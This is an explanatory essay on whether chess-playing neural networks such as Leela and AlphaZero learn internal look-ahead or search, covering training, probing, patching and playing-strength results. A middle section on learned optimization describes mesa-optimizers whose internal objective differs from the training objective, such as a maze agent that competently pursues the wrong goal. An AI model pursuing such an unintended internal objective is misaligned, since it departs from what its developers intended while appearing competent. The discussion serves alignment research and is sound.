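# Learned look-ahead in chess-playing neural networks, and whether it is specific to chess

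## What does it mean for a chess network to look ahead without searching?

Chess programs have traditionally chosen their moves by search. The program tries a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that holds up best against good defence. Stockfish, the engine that usually wins computer tournaments, works this way and examines tens of millions of positions per second. A neural network can instead take in the position and, in one run from input to output (a forward pass), give every legal move a probability without playing out any moves. Some networks of this kind are still strong players, and they solve puzzles in which the first move looks like a blunder until you see what comes two moves later.

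It is not obvious how a chess network can choose good moves without searching. It might have learned rules of thumb about what good moves look like, or it might have learned to compute something about future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of such a computation in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, for certain tactical positions. Interpreting that finding requires understanding how Leela's network learns, how it is laid out, and some distinctions that the word "search" tends to obscure.

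### Training a network on the results of a search

Leela takes its training scheme from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built AlphaZero around a single network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p contains a probability for each move, and v is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The policy network produces p and the value network produces v, though the two share most of their layers.

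An ordinary program outside this network uses it to run Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root. Each simulation moves down the tree from the root, preferring moves at each position that have a high policy probability, that have led to good forecasts so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. At the end, the value network scores the position reached, and the program includes that score in the running average for each move along the way. After 800 simulations (the number used in training), the program counts how often it visited each move at the root. A move that kept looking good will have received most of the visits, and in match play the program chooses the most-visited move. This outer program also applies the rules of chess to work out which position follows each move and when the game is over. The network's guidance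 lets the search be very selective. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and did not lose a game in their 100-game match.

The search also produces the training data. AlphaZero plays against itself and stores, for each position, the visit counts as a probability distribution π, along with the final result z of the game. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

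l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls v towards the actual result. The sum over moves a is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when p equals π. The last term discourages large parameters. For example, if 800 simulations visit one move 600 times, another 160 times and a third 40 times, the loss falls as the network's probabilities approach 75%, 20% and 5%. The network has to produce those probabilities in one pass, without simulations.

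*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same training method for Leela, in which the policy learns from the visit counts at the root and the value network learns from the outcome of the game. However, the Leela network in most look-ahead studies learned from searches that an earlier model had run, not its own. In both cases, a fast procedure learns to reproduce the results of a slow one, which researchers call amortized planning.

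The training loss depends only on the result of the search, not on the tree that produced it. A network could match the visit counts equally well by building something like a tree internally or by linking board features directly to moves. Reading the training code therefore can't show whether the network looks ahead.

Leela's policy is trained to match how often a search visits each move, which isn't quite the same as picking the best move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the search keeps visiting every move with a decent prior probability until its visit count catches up, so the visits stay spread out wherever more than one move is reasonable. The training positions also come from games between players that used search, and a network playing without search will reach different ones. The policy therefore learns to guide a search, and its ability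 to play well alone is something of a by-product.

### Sixty-four squares, sixty-four tokens

Older Leela networks were convolutional, a type common in image recognition, but newer ones are transformers, the design behind language models. They treat each of the board's 64 squares as a token, the way a language model treats a piece of text. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, credit their transformer design with tournament victories over Stockfish and with adding more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength, where a major engine release rarely gains 50.

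Most look-ahead studies use a network called T82, which has 109 million parameters and 15 layers. Its stronger successor, BT4, has 191 million parameters in the same number of layers, as Miłosz and colleagues report. T82 represents each square as a list of 768 numbers. At the input, this list encodes little more than the square's position and which piece, if any, stands on it. In each layer, attention heads move information between squares, and a small network processes each square's list separately.

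Each attention head uses a 64-by-64 table of weights, one for each pair of squares, that set how much information one square takes in from another. T82 has 24 heads per layer, 360 in total, so a single forward pass involves about 1.5 million of these weights. Information can flow between any two squares in either direction. Leela's designers also built some information about how pieces move into the network. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn everything separately for each colour.

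The output step is the part to remember. The network computes two vectors for every square, one for the square as a starting point (the source) and one for it as a landing point (the target). The score for moving a piece from square s to square t is the dot product of the two:

score(s → t) = a(s) · b(t)

Leela produces a 64-by-64 table of move scores, removes the illegal moves, and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The score for a rook move from d4 to h4 depends only on the numbers at d4 and h4, so whatever the network has computed about that move must have reached those two squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about moves further in the future would also sit on the squares they involve. This link between moves and squares is much of what makes Leela convenient to study, because it would be far less clear where to look in an architecture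 that mixed the whole board into every token.

A tree search can run for as long as the clock allows, but T82 makes a single pass through its 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to fit into 15 rounds of information exchange between squares.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner and colleagues use one puzzle as their running example. Black's king is in the corner on h8, and White covers the neighbouring square g8. White plays a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn from h7. That pawn was shielding the king from attack along the h-file, so White's rook now moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate.

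A move here means one action by one player, so the line has three moves, although a club player would call it mate in two. A move's target square is where the piece lands: g6 for the 1st move, g6 again for the 2nd (a capture), and h4 for the 3rd. The full line is the principal variation, the best play for both sides. Without the final rook move, White has given away a knight for nothing. So when Leela's policy gives the knight move a high probability, we can ask whether information about the rook and h4 contributed to that probability.

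Researchers go after this with a few standard methods. Activation patching replaces part of the network's internal state with the state from another input. You run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, then run the puzzle again with the numbers at one square, in one layer, taken from the copy. If the output changes a lot, it depended on what those numbers carried. In the example puzzle the alteration is on h6, which lies between the rook's landing square and the black king. (T82 normally receives the last eight board states, which would make altered copies awkward to construct, so Jenner and colleagues first fine-tuned it to work from the current position alone.)

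Ablation, a blunter method than patching, sets a component's contribution to zero. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given fact from the network's internal state, such as the target square of the third move. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it, so patching and ablation provide stronger evidence.

Researchers usually report effects on a move's probability p in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). In Jenner and colleagues' example, a drop of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%. The same drop takes a move from 99% to only about 94%, so percentages would make equal effects look very unequal.

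### Five ways to arrive at the same move

The simplest explanation is a one-move heuristic. Knight checks beside a cornered king are often good, so the network raises the score of the knight move regardless of h4. An easy test is to add a black knight on g2, where it guards h4. Black can then capture the rook, so the combination fails. A heuristic about knight checks would still give the sacrifice the same high score. If the score drops sharply instead, the network's calculation depends on something about the third move.

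The network may have found the move by recognising a multi-move pattern, though. Jenner also wrote a 2024 post with the paper's title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and a commenter there explained this puzzle without look-ahead. In the commenter's account, the network learns in training that the knight move tends to be right when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. Later it learns exceptions. The move is wrong if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. The commenter adds that a human would also play the move instantly in a blitz game, just from recognising the position.

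A pattern with enough exceptions passes the g2 test. It also depends on information about h4, so patching that square would damage it just as it would damage real look-ahead. But it should fail on combinations missing from the training data. If no training game had a bishop dropping back to block this kind of mate, the pattern contains no such exception, whereas a network that follows the line to the rook check can apply what it has learned elsewhere about bishops blocking checks. The commenter proposed testing this by training a network to predict both the best move and whether a forced mate exists, with one tactical motif removed from the mate-prediction examples only. Unlike a network that relies on patterns alone, one that looks ahead should still predict mates involving that motif, because it can still find the moves and assess where they lead.

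Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two cases. A network might learn the trick only for these exact squares, or also for their mirror image, or for rook mates on every file, or for mates by other pieces. That seems right, and at some point a "pattern" that covers every piece on every file is too general to be called a pattern. But the ends of the continuum still differ, and the commenter's point was that a network near the pattern end could produce much of the same evidence as one near the other end.

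Look-ahead means that the network internally represents a future move and uses that representation to choose the present one. In the puzzle, something inside the network would represent the rook landing on h4 after the capture, and the score of the knight move would depend on it. Good evidence would be a probe that reads the third move from the network's activations, interventions showing that the output depends on that representation, and the same components playing this role for different pieces in many positions. Look-ahead doesn't require considering more than one line of play. As Jenner notes, a network could follow a single promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move by rule of thumb.

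Internal search requires comparing lines of play. If White's other candidate is a quiet queen move, a network that searches would follow that line as well as the knight line, and choose between them by comparing the two continuations. An experiment could test this by patching the later moves of the rejected queen line inside the network so that they look winning, while leaving the knight line unchanged. If the network compares lines, its preference should shift to the queen move. If it follows only the knight line, it contains no queen continuation to patch. Jenner and colleagues did not test for comparison and claim only look-ahead, though Jenner strongly suspected that Leela does sometimes weigh several lines.

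Even a complete search inside the network might work only for winning at chess. A reusable (or retargetable) search is one whose goal or rules can change while the procedure stays the same. AlphaZero's external search comes close to this. Silver and colleagues ran the same algorithm on chess, shogi and Go by giving it different rules, although they had to train a separate network for each game. To test for the same property inside a network, you would change only the goal, for instance so that White tries to keep as many pawns as possible, and check whether the network now finds good multi-move plans for keeping pawns. If it just plays bad chess, any search it had worked only for winning.

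These possibilities can also coexist in one network. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and it would be odd if it did, since many positions have an obvious move.

### Learned optimization and the "goal slot"

Whether a learned search is reusable matters to AI safety researchers because of an argument that predates the Leela experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the optimizer is the person who designed it, not the cap. Training a network resembles designing the cap, and often the resulting network does no search either. But training could also produce a network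 that runs its own search, which they call a mesa-optimizer, with an objective that no programmer wrote down. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn the objective of reaching red things, and in a maze with blue doors it will then competently go to the wrong place. They call the challenge of making the internal objective match the training objective the inner alignment problem.

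Chess appears in their argument as a task that might force the issue. A plain network that played chess well, they write, "plausibly would have to learn" to do something like a tree search internally. They back this with a toy model. Let training have a total budget P of optimization to spend, let the environment contain N situations that each need a different policy, and let f(x) be the cost of producing a network that can do x units of optimization for itself at run time. Each situation then benefits from

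(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, training's direct contribution is divided among more cases, while x applies in full to each. Chess has an enormous number of positions, so the model favours search. The same paper also gives reasons to expect the opposite for Leela, so theory alone doesn't settle whether its network would learn to search. Limits on running time favour ready-made heuristics, and 15 layers is a tight limit. Leela also has a hard-coded tree search, which reduces the need for a learned one.

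Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed an approach called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a trained AI system contains a general-purpose search process and an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. Researchers would locate both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem but leave open the choice of a good target. The approach works only if the search has a place where the goal can be swapped. Wentworth accepts that this assumption could fail, and adds that a system without retargetable search might not be so dangerous.

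One objection in the discussion under Wentworth's post is that a fast search relies on shortcuts specific to its goal. If Stockfish were retargeted to maximize its number of pawns, its heuristics for which moves are likely to win would no longer help, and its endgame tables would probably need to be recomputed from scratch. Wentworth's answer to a similar worry was that many shortcuts depend on the environment instead. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide in a maze whatever the start and end points are. Chess knowledge plausibly includes both kinds, since knowing how a bishop moves is useful for any goal on a chessboard but a feel for winning endgames is not. Jenner thought a retargetable search was quite unlikely in Leela. Any search in the network would probably be full of chess-specific heuristics, and it could work without representing the objective of winning.

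## How well do chess networks play without search?

If a chess network played badly without a search program, we would have little reason to look for search inside it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, measured AlphaZero's network at 1620 Elo when it played the move with the highest policy probability, and at 2502 with 400 simulations of tree search. (A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above about 91%.) Most of AlphaZero's skill therefore seemed to come from the search program. Ruoss and colleagues then trained a larger network that closed most of that gap without search, and Leela's networks have since improved on that result.

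### Fifteen billion labels from Stockfish

The Google DeepMind team started from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess, played mostly by humans of widely varying strength. They extracted about 530 million positions and had Stockfish 16 spend up to 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took roughly 24 years of engine time. They released the data as ChessBench with a revised version of the paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024).

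Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which the team converted to a chance of winning:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" converts Stockfish's evaluations into win percentages, so an advantage of one pawn becomes 59% and three pawns 75%. It divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trains transformers to predict the right bin.

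Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets:

- Action values: the network receives a position and a move, and estimates the win percentage Stockfish gave that move. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the highest estimate.
- State values: the network receives only a position and estimates its win percentage. The program tries each legal move on a board, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
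- Best moves: the network receives a position and gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, with Stockfish's top choice as the correct answer. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, and it needs one run per decision.

Small networks of 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained to predict action values, compared with 77.5% for state values and 65.7% for best moves. Much of that lead came from the amount of data, since each position supplies about 29 action values but only one state value or best move. Best-move labels also carry less information, because they don't distinguish a second choice that is nearly as good from one that loses the queen.

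The main results therefore come from three action-value networks. The smallest, with 9 million parameters, reached 2007 Elo in a tournament among the engines and solved 85.5% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The 136-million-parameter network reached 2224 Elo and solved 92.1%, and the 270-million-parameter network reached 2299 Elo and solved 93.5%. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Just 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the scores. The largest network also played blitz (fast games) on Lichess, where it was rated 2895 against humans but 2299 against other bots.

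Stockfish, the network's teacher, was still clearly better. With the same 50 milliseconds per legal move, it had a tournament rating of 2706 and solved 99.1% of the puzzles. The network was rated 407 points lower, so it would be expected to score about 9% against Stockfish. It also failed about seven times as many puzzles, and it picked Stockfish's top move in 69.4% of test positions. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale would close the gap.

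In a completely won position, such a network can't tell a quick mate from a slow one, because every move that keeps the win gets a label of 100%. In one game, the smallest network could have forced mate in three but chose a mate in five. The network also has no record of its earlier choices, so it must work out any plan it has afresh at every move. It may switch to a different winning line on the next turn, and sometimes it never finishes the game. To work around this, the team let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated them above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

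### Trying every legal move once

The action-value program runs its network on every legal move but doesn't search beyond that one step. In a position with 30 legal moves, it runs the network 30 times and plays the move with the highest value. It never generates a reply by the opponent, and the result of one run has no effect on what the next run examines. A full tree search three moves deep, with 30 options each time, would reach 27,000 positions and pass their values back up the tree, so that a strong reply by the opponent lowers the value of the move that allowed it.

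It is less clear that the state-value program plays without search, because it makes each move on a board before evaluating the resulting position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes an agent of this kind as "emulating a search of depth 1". That is fair, though a depth-1 search looks only one move ahead, so the network must still evaluate each position without examining the opponent's replies.

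In the knight sacrifice on g6, the program plays the knight move, and the state-value network receives a position in which Black can capture the knight. To score this position as winning for White, the network has to account for the 2nd and 3rd moves, Black's capture and the rook's mate on h4, without help from the program. An action-value network receives the original board and a token that names the knight move, so it has to account for all three moves itself.

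### Leela's networks in a single pass

Leela's networks have both a policy output and a value output, so researchers can test the same network using the policy with one pass per decision or the value output with the one-move lookup. Monroe and Chalmers did this in 2024 with a 243-million-parameter transformer trained on 500 million games of self-play. With a single pass, its policy was rated 2347, higher than the 270-million-parameter DeepMind network, and used about a thirtieth of the computation. With the one-move lookup, the transformer was rated 2385.

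In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues published newer figures for the network that Miłosz and colleagues identify as BT4. The table combines these with the earlier measurements. Both tournaments fixed the DeepMind network's rating at 2299, but they had different entrants, so small rating differences between the tournaments mean little.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
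| AlphaZero, policy | one pass | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero, value | one pass per legal move | 1853 | 82.1% |
| Older convolutional Leela, policy | one pass | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270M | one pass per legal move | 2299 | 93.5% |
| BT4, policy | one pass | 2374 | 93.5% |
| BT4, value | one pass per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | tree search | 2502 | 95.8% |
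| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | tree search | 2706 | 99.1% |

With a single forward pass, BT4 plays at least as well as the DeepMind network does with one pass for every legal move, and it uses about 1/56 of the computation. With the lookup, BT4 comes close to AlphaZero with a full tree search, and solves more puzzles than AlphaZero does. T82, the weaker of the two Leela transformers, still has a Lichess rating above 2600 using its policy alone.

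The lookup cuts BT4's puzzle failures from 6.5% to 2.8%, probably in part because the program has already played the first move, which leaves a shorter line for the network to handle. But the two outputs were also trained on different targets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the shorter line.

Part of the networks' single-pass strength comes from chess knowledge built into their design. Monroe and colleagues added a component called Geometric Attention Bias, which uses a compressed description of the position to adjust how strongly each square attends to every other square. Two squares on an open diagonal can then exchange information easily, even from opposite corners. In a network of about 4 million parameters, the component added 83 Elo compared with a standard positional encoding. A network built this way has less to learn about the geometry of chess, so its strength is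 weaker evidence of a general ability to plan.

In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that transformers reached almost identical strength whether they learned from games played by convolutional networks or by other transformers. They concluded that the combined strength of the network and search that produced the games mattered more than the type of network.

### Training past imitation

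If Leela's policy learned only to imitate a search, it might play better without one after being trained to play that way. Miłosz and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by having BT4 play itself without search.

The method runs 1,024 games at once and draws each move from the network's policy. The value output estimates the expected score v for the player to move, here on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After move a leads from position s to position s′, the training program computes how much the move helped:

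A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

The first term is 1 − v(s′) because it is now the opponent's turn. If White's expected score was 0.5 before a move and Black's is 0.3 after it, A is 0.2, and training makes that move more likely. If A is negative, training makes the move less likely.

This procedure can only reward moves that the network tries, so it may settle on one option before it has found a better one. When Miłosz and colleagues trained with no safeguard, a single four-move opening line ended up with 99.9% of the probability. To prevent this they added a penalty for drifting from the original policy, π₀:

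β Σ π₀(a) log [π₀(a) / π(a)]

The sum runs over legal moves, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows quickly when the new policy π gives almost no probability to a move that had a high probability under π₀, so the network keeps trying such moves. The usual alternative, a bonus for spreading probability over all moves, also encourages terrible moves.

Removing the mismatch with imitation helped a little, at least over a short training run. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 Elo, with a margin of error of 8.3, and it scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.7% on a larger set of 100,000 puzzles. A variant that plays less randomly once the result is clear reached 94.9%. Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many runs exaggerates the gain in Elo.

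In 71% of the positions where the original network went wrong, its second choice was the right move. Of the positions it got wrong, the trained network solved about 41% of those where the original had given the solution more than a 30% probability, and none of the 390 where it had given less than 5%. Training seems to have reordered moves that the network already rated highly, without teaching it to find combinations it had missed entirely. This fits Sandmann and colleagues' finding that Leela's late layers sometimes demote a winning move.

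Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of BT4 directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of new puzzles, the best result in the study, but lost 258 Elo. They attribute the loss to training on a fixed set of outside positions, which differ from those the network reaches in its own games. Most look-ahead research uses puzzles, but even within one architecture a better puzzle solver can be a much worse player, so neither score can substitute for the other.

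### How a fast network absorbs a slow search

Training on Stockfish's evaluations is amortized planning, just like Leela's training on visit counts.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trace the idea back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. Let h be a function that scores a position directly. A slow procedure P looks two moves ahead from position s and scores what it finds with h:

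P(h)(s) = max over a of min over b of h(s_ab)

Here a is the player's move, b is the reply, and s_ab is the position after both. Suppose the player has two moves. The first allows replies that lead to scores of 0.7 and 0.2, and the second allows replies that lead to 0.5 and 0.4. A good opponent will choose the reply that leads to 0.2 after the first move and 0.4 after the second, so the second move is better and P returns 0.4. Training then adjusts h into a function h′ that returns 0.4 for s immediately.

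The next round runs the same two-move search on top of h′. Since h′ already reflects two further moves, the result reflects four. If every round copied its search perfectly, the function could replace ever deeper searches without taking longer to run. AlphaZero's training follows this loop with Monte Carlo tree search in place of P. In practice, each copy is imperfect, and errors can build up over the rounds.

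Tsilivis and colleagues say that a network has internalized a slow procedure if it gives the same output on every input in less time and belongs to the same class as the network the slow procedure used. Copying Stockfish into a transformer doesn't meet the second condition, so it counts as distillation. The first condition, like Leela's training loss, concerns only outputs.

Their experiments suggest that such networks often don't follow the original steps. The task was to add up a list of numbers modulo n, for example 25 numbers modulo 7. Transformers failed when trained only on final answers, but succeeded when they learned to write out every running total. When the researchers gradually removed the running totals from the training data, many transformers learned to give the answer directly, and sometimes a single layer was enough. One layer can't work through 25 additions in sequence,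 so these networks must do much of the work in parallel.

Two other results support this. For a fixed number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones, although a step-by-step procedure would need depth. Sums modulo a prime were also harder to absorb. A sum modulo 12 splits into separate sums modulo 3 and modulo 4, which a network can compute in parallel, but a sum modulo 11 doesn't split. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this explains the difference. They also proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to find whether a hidden subset of bits has an odd or even total if the steps are removed gradually, although learning this directly is computationally hard.

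Chess networks train only on the search's final output, without the intermediate steps, and the adding networks failed in that setting. Chess is probably easier to learn this way because partial knowledge helps. Counting the pieces already predicts a good deal of Stockfish's evaluation, whereas a sum that leaves out one random number is no better than a guess. AlphaZero's early targets may also be easier to learn because they come from searches guided by a weak network. But the DeepMind network learned from full-strength Stockfish from the beginning, so a gradual start can't be essential.

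Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters fixed, partly because a network could in principle carry out one step of a search per layer. Puzzle accuracy was 40.5% with 4 layers, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, although 2 layers did better than 4. If these networks ran a search that got deeper with every layer, you might expect 32 layers to beat 16. But the deeper networks were also narrower, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The results are also consistent with a short look-ahead that fits into 8 or 16 layers.

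The adding networks also often became less accurate on lists drawn from a different distribution as the running totals were removed from training, even where they stayed nearly perfect on familiar lists. An external chess search is less prone to this problem because it applies the rules exactly in any position. A network that has internalized a search might reproduce that search's choices only in positions like those it trained on. Tests of a similar transformer on chess variants bear directly on this possibility.

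### The dispute over "without search"

Critics disputed both claims in the DeepMind paper's original title, that its network played at grandmaster level and that it did so without search. In the LessWrong post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a critic named Arjun pointed out that the 2895 rating came from about 150 blitz games against people who had chosen to challenge a bot, an unusual group. The DeepMind researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against humans, and Arjun accepted that it was as good as they described.

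Blitz favors networks that play without search, though. As a commenter on the post noted, a player that does no tree search doesn't improve with more thinking time, whereas a human does, so slow games would be a harder test. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" partly because nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

"Without search" accurately describes BT4's policy at the moment it chooses a move. The phrase is a little loose for the DeepMind player, which tried every legal move and sometimes used Stockfish to finish won games. It doesn't describe how either network was trained, because a search engine produced the labels, and it leaves open whether a search takes place inside the network. Ruoss and colleagues mostly wrote "explicit search", which is better, and their paper's later title drops "without search".

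They also concluded that their results support viewing transformers as "a powerful technique for general algorithm approximation" rather than just pattern recognizers. This goes too far, because the results show only that a transformer can approximate Stockfish's outputs, even on new positions. A large enough collection of patterns might manage that too, and the playing results don't rule it out.

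Some of the networks' strength clearly comes from recognising structures rather than calculating further than an engine can. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position against Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its advantage as equivalent to seven pawns. In one pass, Monroe and Chalmers' transformer gave a 76.3% probability of a draw and put 92.8% on the only move that held it. Recognising a fortress works much better than searching further ahead, since nothing happens for as far as the search can reach.

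Monroe and Chalmers also credit the network with long-term planning because it found each of White's moves in a famous game where Nigel Short marched his king up the board to help attack. But the network chose each move in a separate pass, with the king already further along each time. A network that had planned the whole march would choose those moves, but so might one that only recognised a good king move four times in a row. Ratings don't distinguish planning from recognition either, because the knight sacrifice on g6 counts the same however the network found it.

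## What did probing AlphaZero for chess concepts show?

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the internal state of AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, two years before the Leela experiments. They wanted to know whether a network that had never seen a human game would still come to represent concepts human players talk about, such as material and king safety. They weren't trying to find look-ahead, but a few of their results concern the next move, and a follow-up study worked with whole lines of play.

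### Turning chess knowledge into numbers

Training a probe requires a correct answer for every training position, so McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The simplest return 1 if, for example, the player to move still has both bishops, and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, whose evaluation function has separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The team also wrote 116 concepts, including whether the player to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to the king. AlphaZero's training used none of these labels.

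The network they studied is convolutional and has 20 blocks. Each block adds its result to the numbers it receives, and the policy and value outputs both read from the last one. For every concept and every block, the team trained a separate linear probe on up to 100,000 positions, mostly from human games:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the block's activations and w is a list of weights. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the result into a probability. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, so each probe relies on relatively few activations. The network stays fixed.

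The team then scored the probes on 30,000 positions the probes hadn't been trained on. For numerical concepts, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that 50% correct scores 0 and 90% correct scores 0.8.

The probes' simplicity matters because a powerful enough probe could compute these concepts from the raw position, which determines who is in check and, in principle, the whole principal variation. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum, so when it succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation.

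As a check, McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. For many concepts, the probes scored poorly on both, so the trained network's high scores on those concepts reflect something it learned. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

### Concepts by layer and training step

The team repeated all of this on copies of the network saved during a million steps of training, and plotted each concept's score against training step and layer. For many concepts, the score stays low until about 32,000 steps and then climbs quickly, and within the trained network it rises over roughly the first ten blocks and then levels off.

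Some concepts behave differently:

| Concept | What the probe predicts | Pattern in the plots |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Stockfish's score for the pieces on the board | After about 100,000 steps, harder to read from the later layers |
| Threats | Stockfish's score for threats | Becomes easier to read during training, then harder again |
| Imbalance | Stockfish's adjustment for combinations of pieces | Readable from early layers but not from the last block |
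| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give mate in one move | Keeps improving through the layers |

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the longer preprint of the study, reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score, so the probe accounts for more than three-quarters of the variation in that score.

The sudden rise at 32,000 steps coincides with a jump in playing strength. The version of the network saved at 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 steps in all 100 games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied games between saved versions before he saw the other results, and he thought the 16,000-step version had only a crude understanding of material.

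The levelling off around the tenth block is more relevant to look-ahead. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later blocks either select the move or compute features outside their set of concepts. They also tried splitting the activations into recurring components without human labels, but couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers. So about half of the network remained largely unexplained and could easily contain a computation over future moves.

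Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but accuracy may have fallen for more ordinary reasons, such as the network dropping information it no longer needed or storing it in a form the probe couldn't read.

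Some of the concepts McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero, such as checks and pins, would be useful for almost any goal on a chessboard, while king safety matters mainly because the goal is checkmate. But identifying these concepts can't show whether the network could work with a different goal.

### Mate threats and hanging queens

The mate-threat concept is whether the player to move could be checkmated by the opponent in one move. McGrath and colleagues write that the result shows "some one-step planning is arguably encoded", and the preprint describes this as look-ahead of at least a single move.

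This is a weaker kind of look-ahead than the knight sacrifice on g6 requires. A mate threat is a fact about the present board. You can find it by imagining that the opponent moves now and checking each possible move, but you could also recognise a common mating pattern, such as a protected queen next to the king. The player to move will normally prevent the mate, so the threatened move usually isn't part of the line the network should expect. In the g6 puzzle, the rook's move to h4 makes the sacrifice work, but a complete list of threats in the puzzle's starting position would leave it out, because the pawn on h7 still shields the king and the move isn't even a check.

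The steady improvement through the layers could occur without step-by-step calculation. Recognising mate requires combining facts about the attackers, the escape squares and the pieces that could block. AlphaZero's convolutions pass information only between nearby squares, so combining these facts would take several layers even if the network never considered a move.

The other evidence comes from the probe's mistakes. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. If Black's queen has just taken White's, for example, a plain count of the pieces puts White a queen down, even though White is about to capture Black's queen in return.

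Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because its search continues until the captures are over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and use the value network to score the position. McGrath and colleagues therefore suggest that the network has to encode a minimal form of look-ahead, which affects the probe's predictions.

That explanation is sensible, but it rests on a dozen positions chosen because they were extreme. A network could also get these positions right by treating an attacked queen as already lost when it is the opponent's turn. It would then predict the capture without representing the position after it.

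### Present in the network, or used by it?

McGrath and colleagues accept that concept-based methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. Some of the information recovered by a probe may be a by-product of another calculation, and some may be recoverable only because it correlates with something else. For instance, a side with more material often has a safer king, so a probe for king safety could get part of its score from information about material.

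To connect the concepts to what the network does, the team fitted a second model that predicts the value output v from the concept scores alone:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

The vector c holds the scores for one position, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only the differences in the number of each piece, the fitted weights approached the piece values beginners learn after about 128,000 training steps. When c contained Stockfish's broader terms instead, material and space had measurable weights after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps.

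Imbalance had almost no weight in the trained network's evaluation of a position, even though a probe could read it from the early layers. From the probe alone, McGrath and colleagues might have concluded that AlphaZero used imbalance to evaluate positions.

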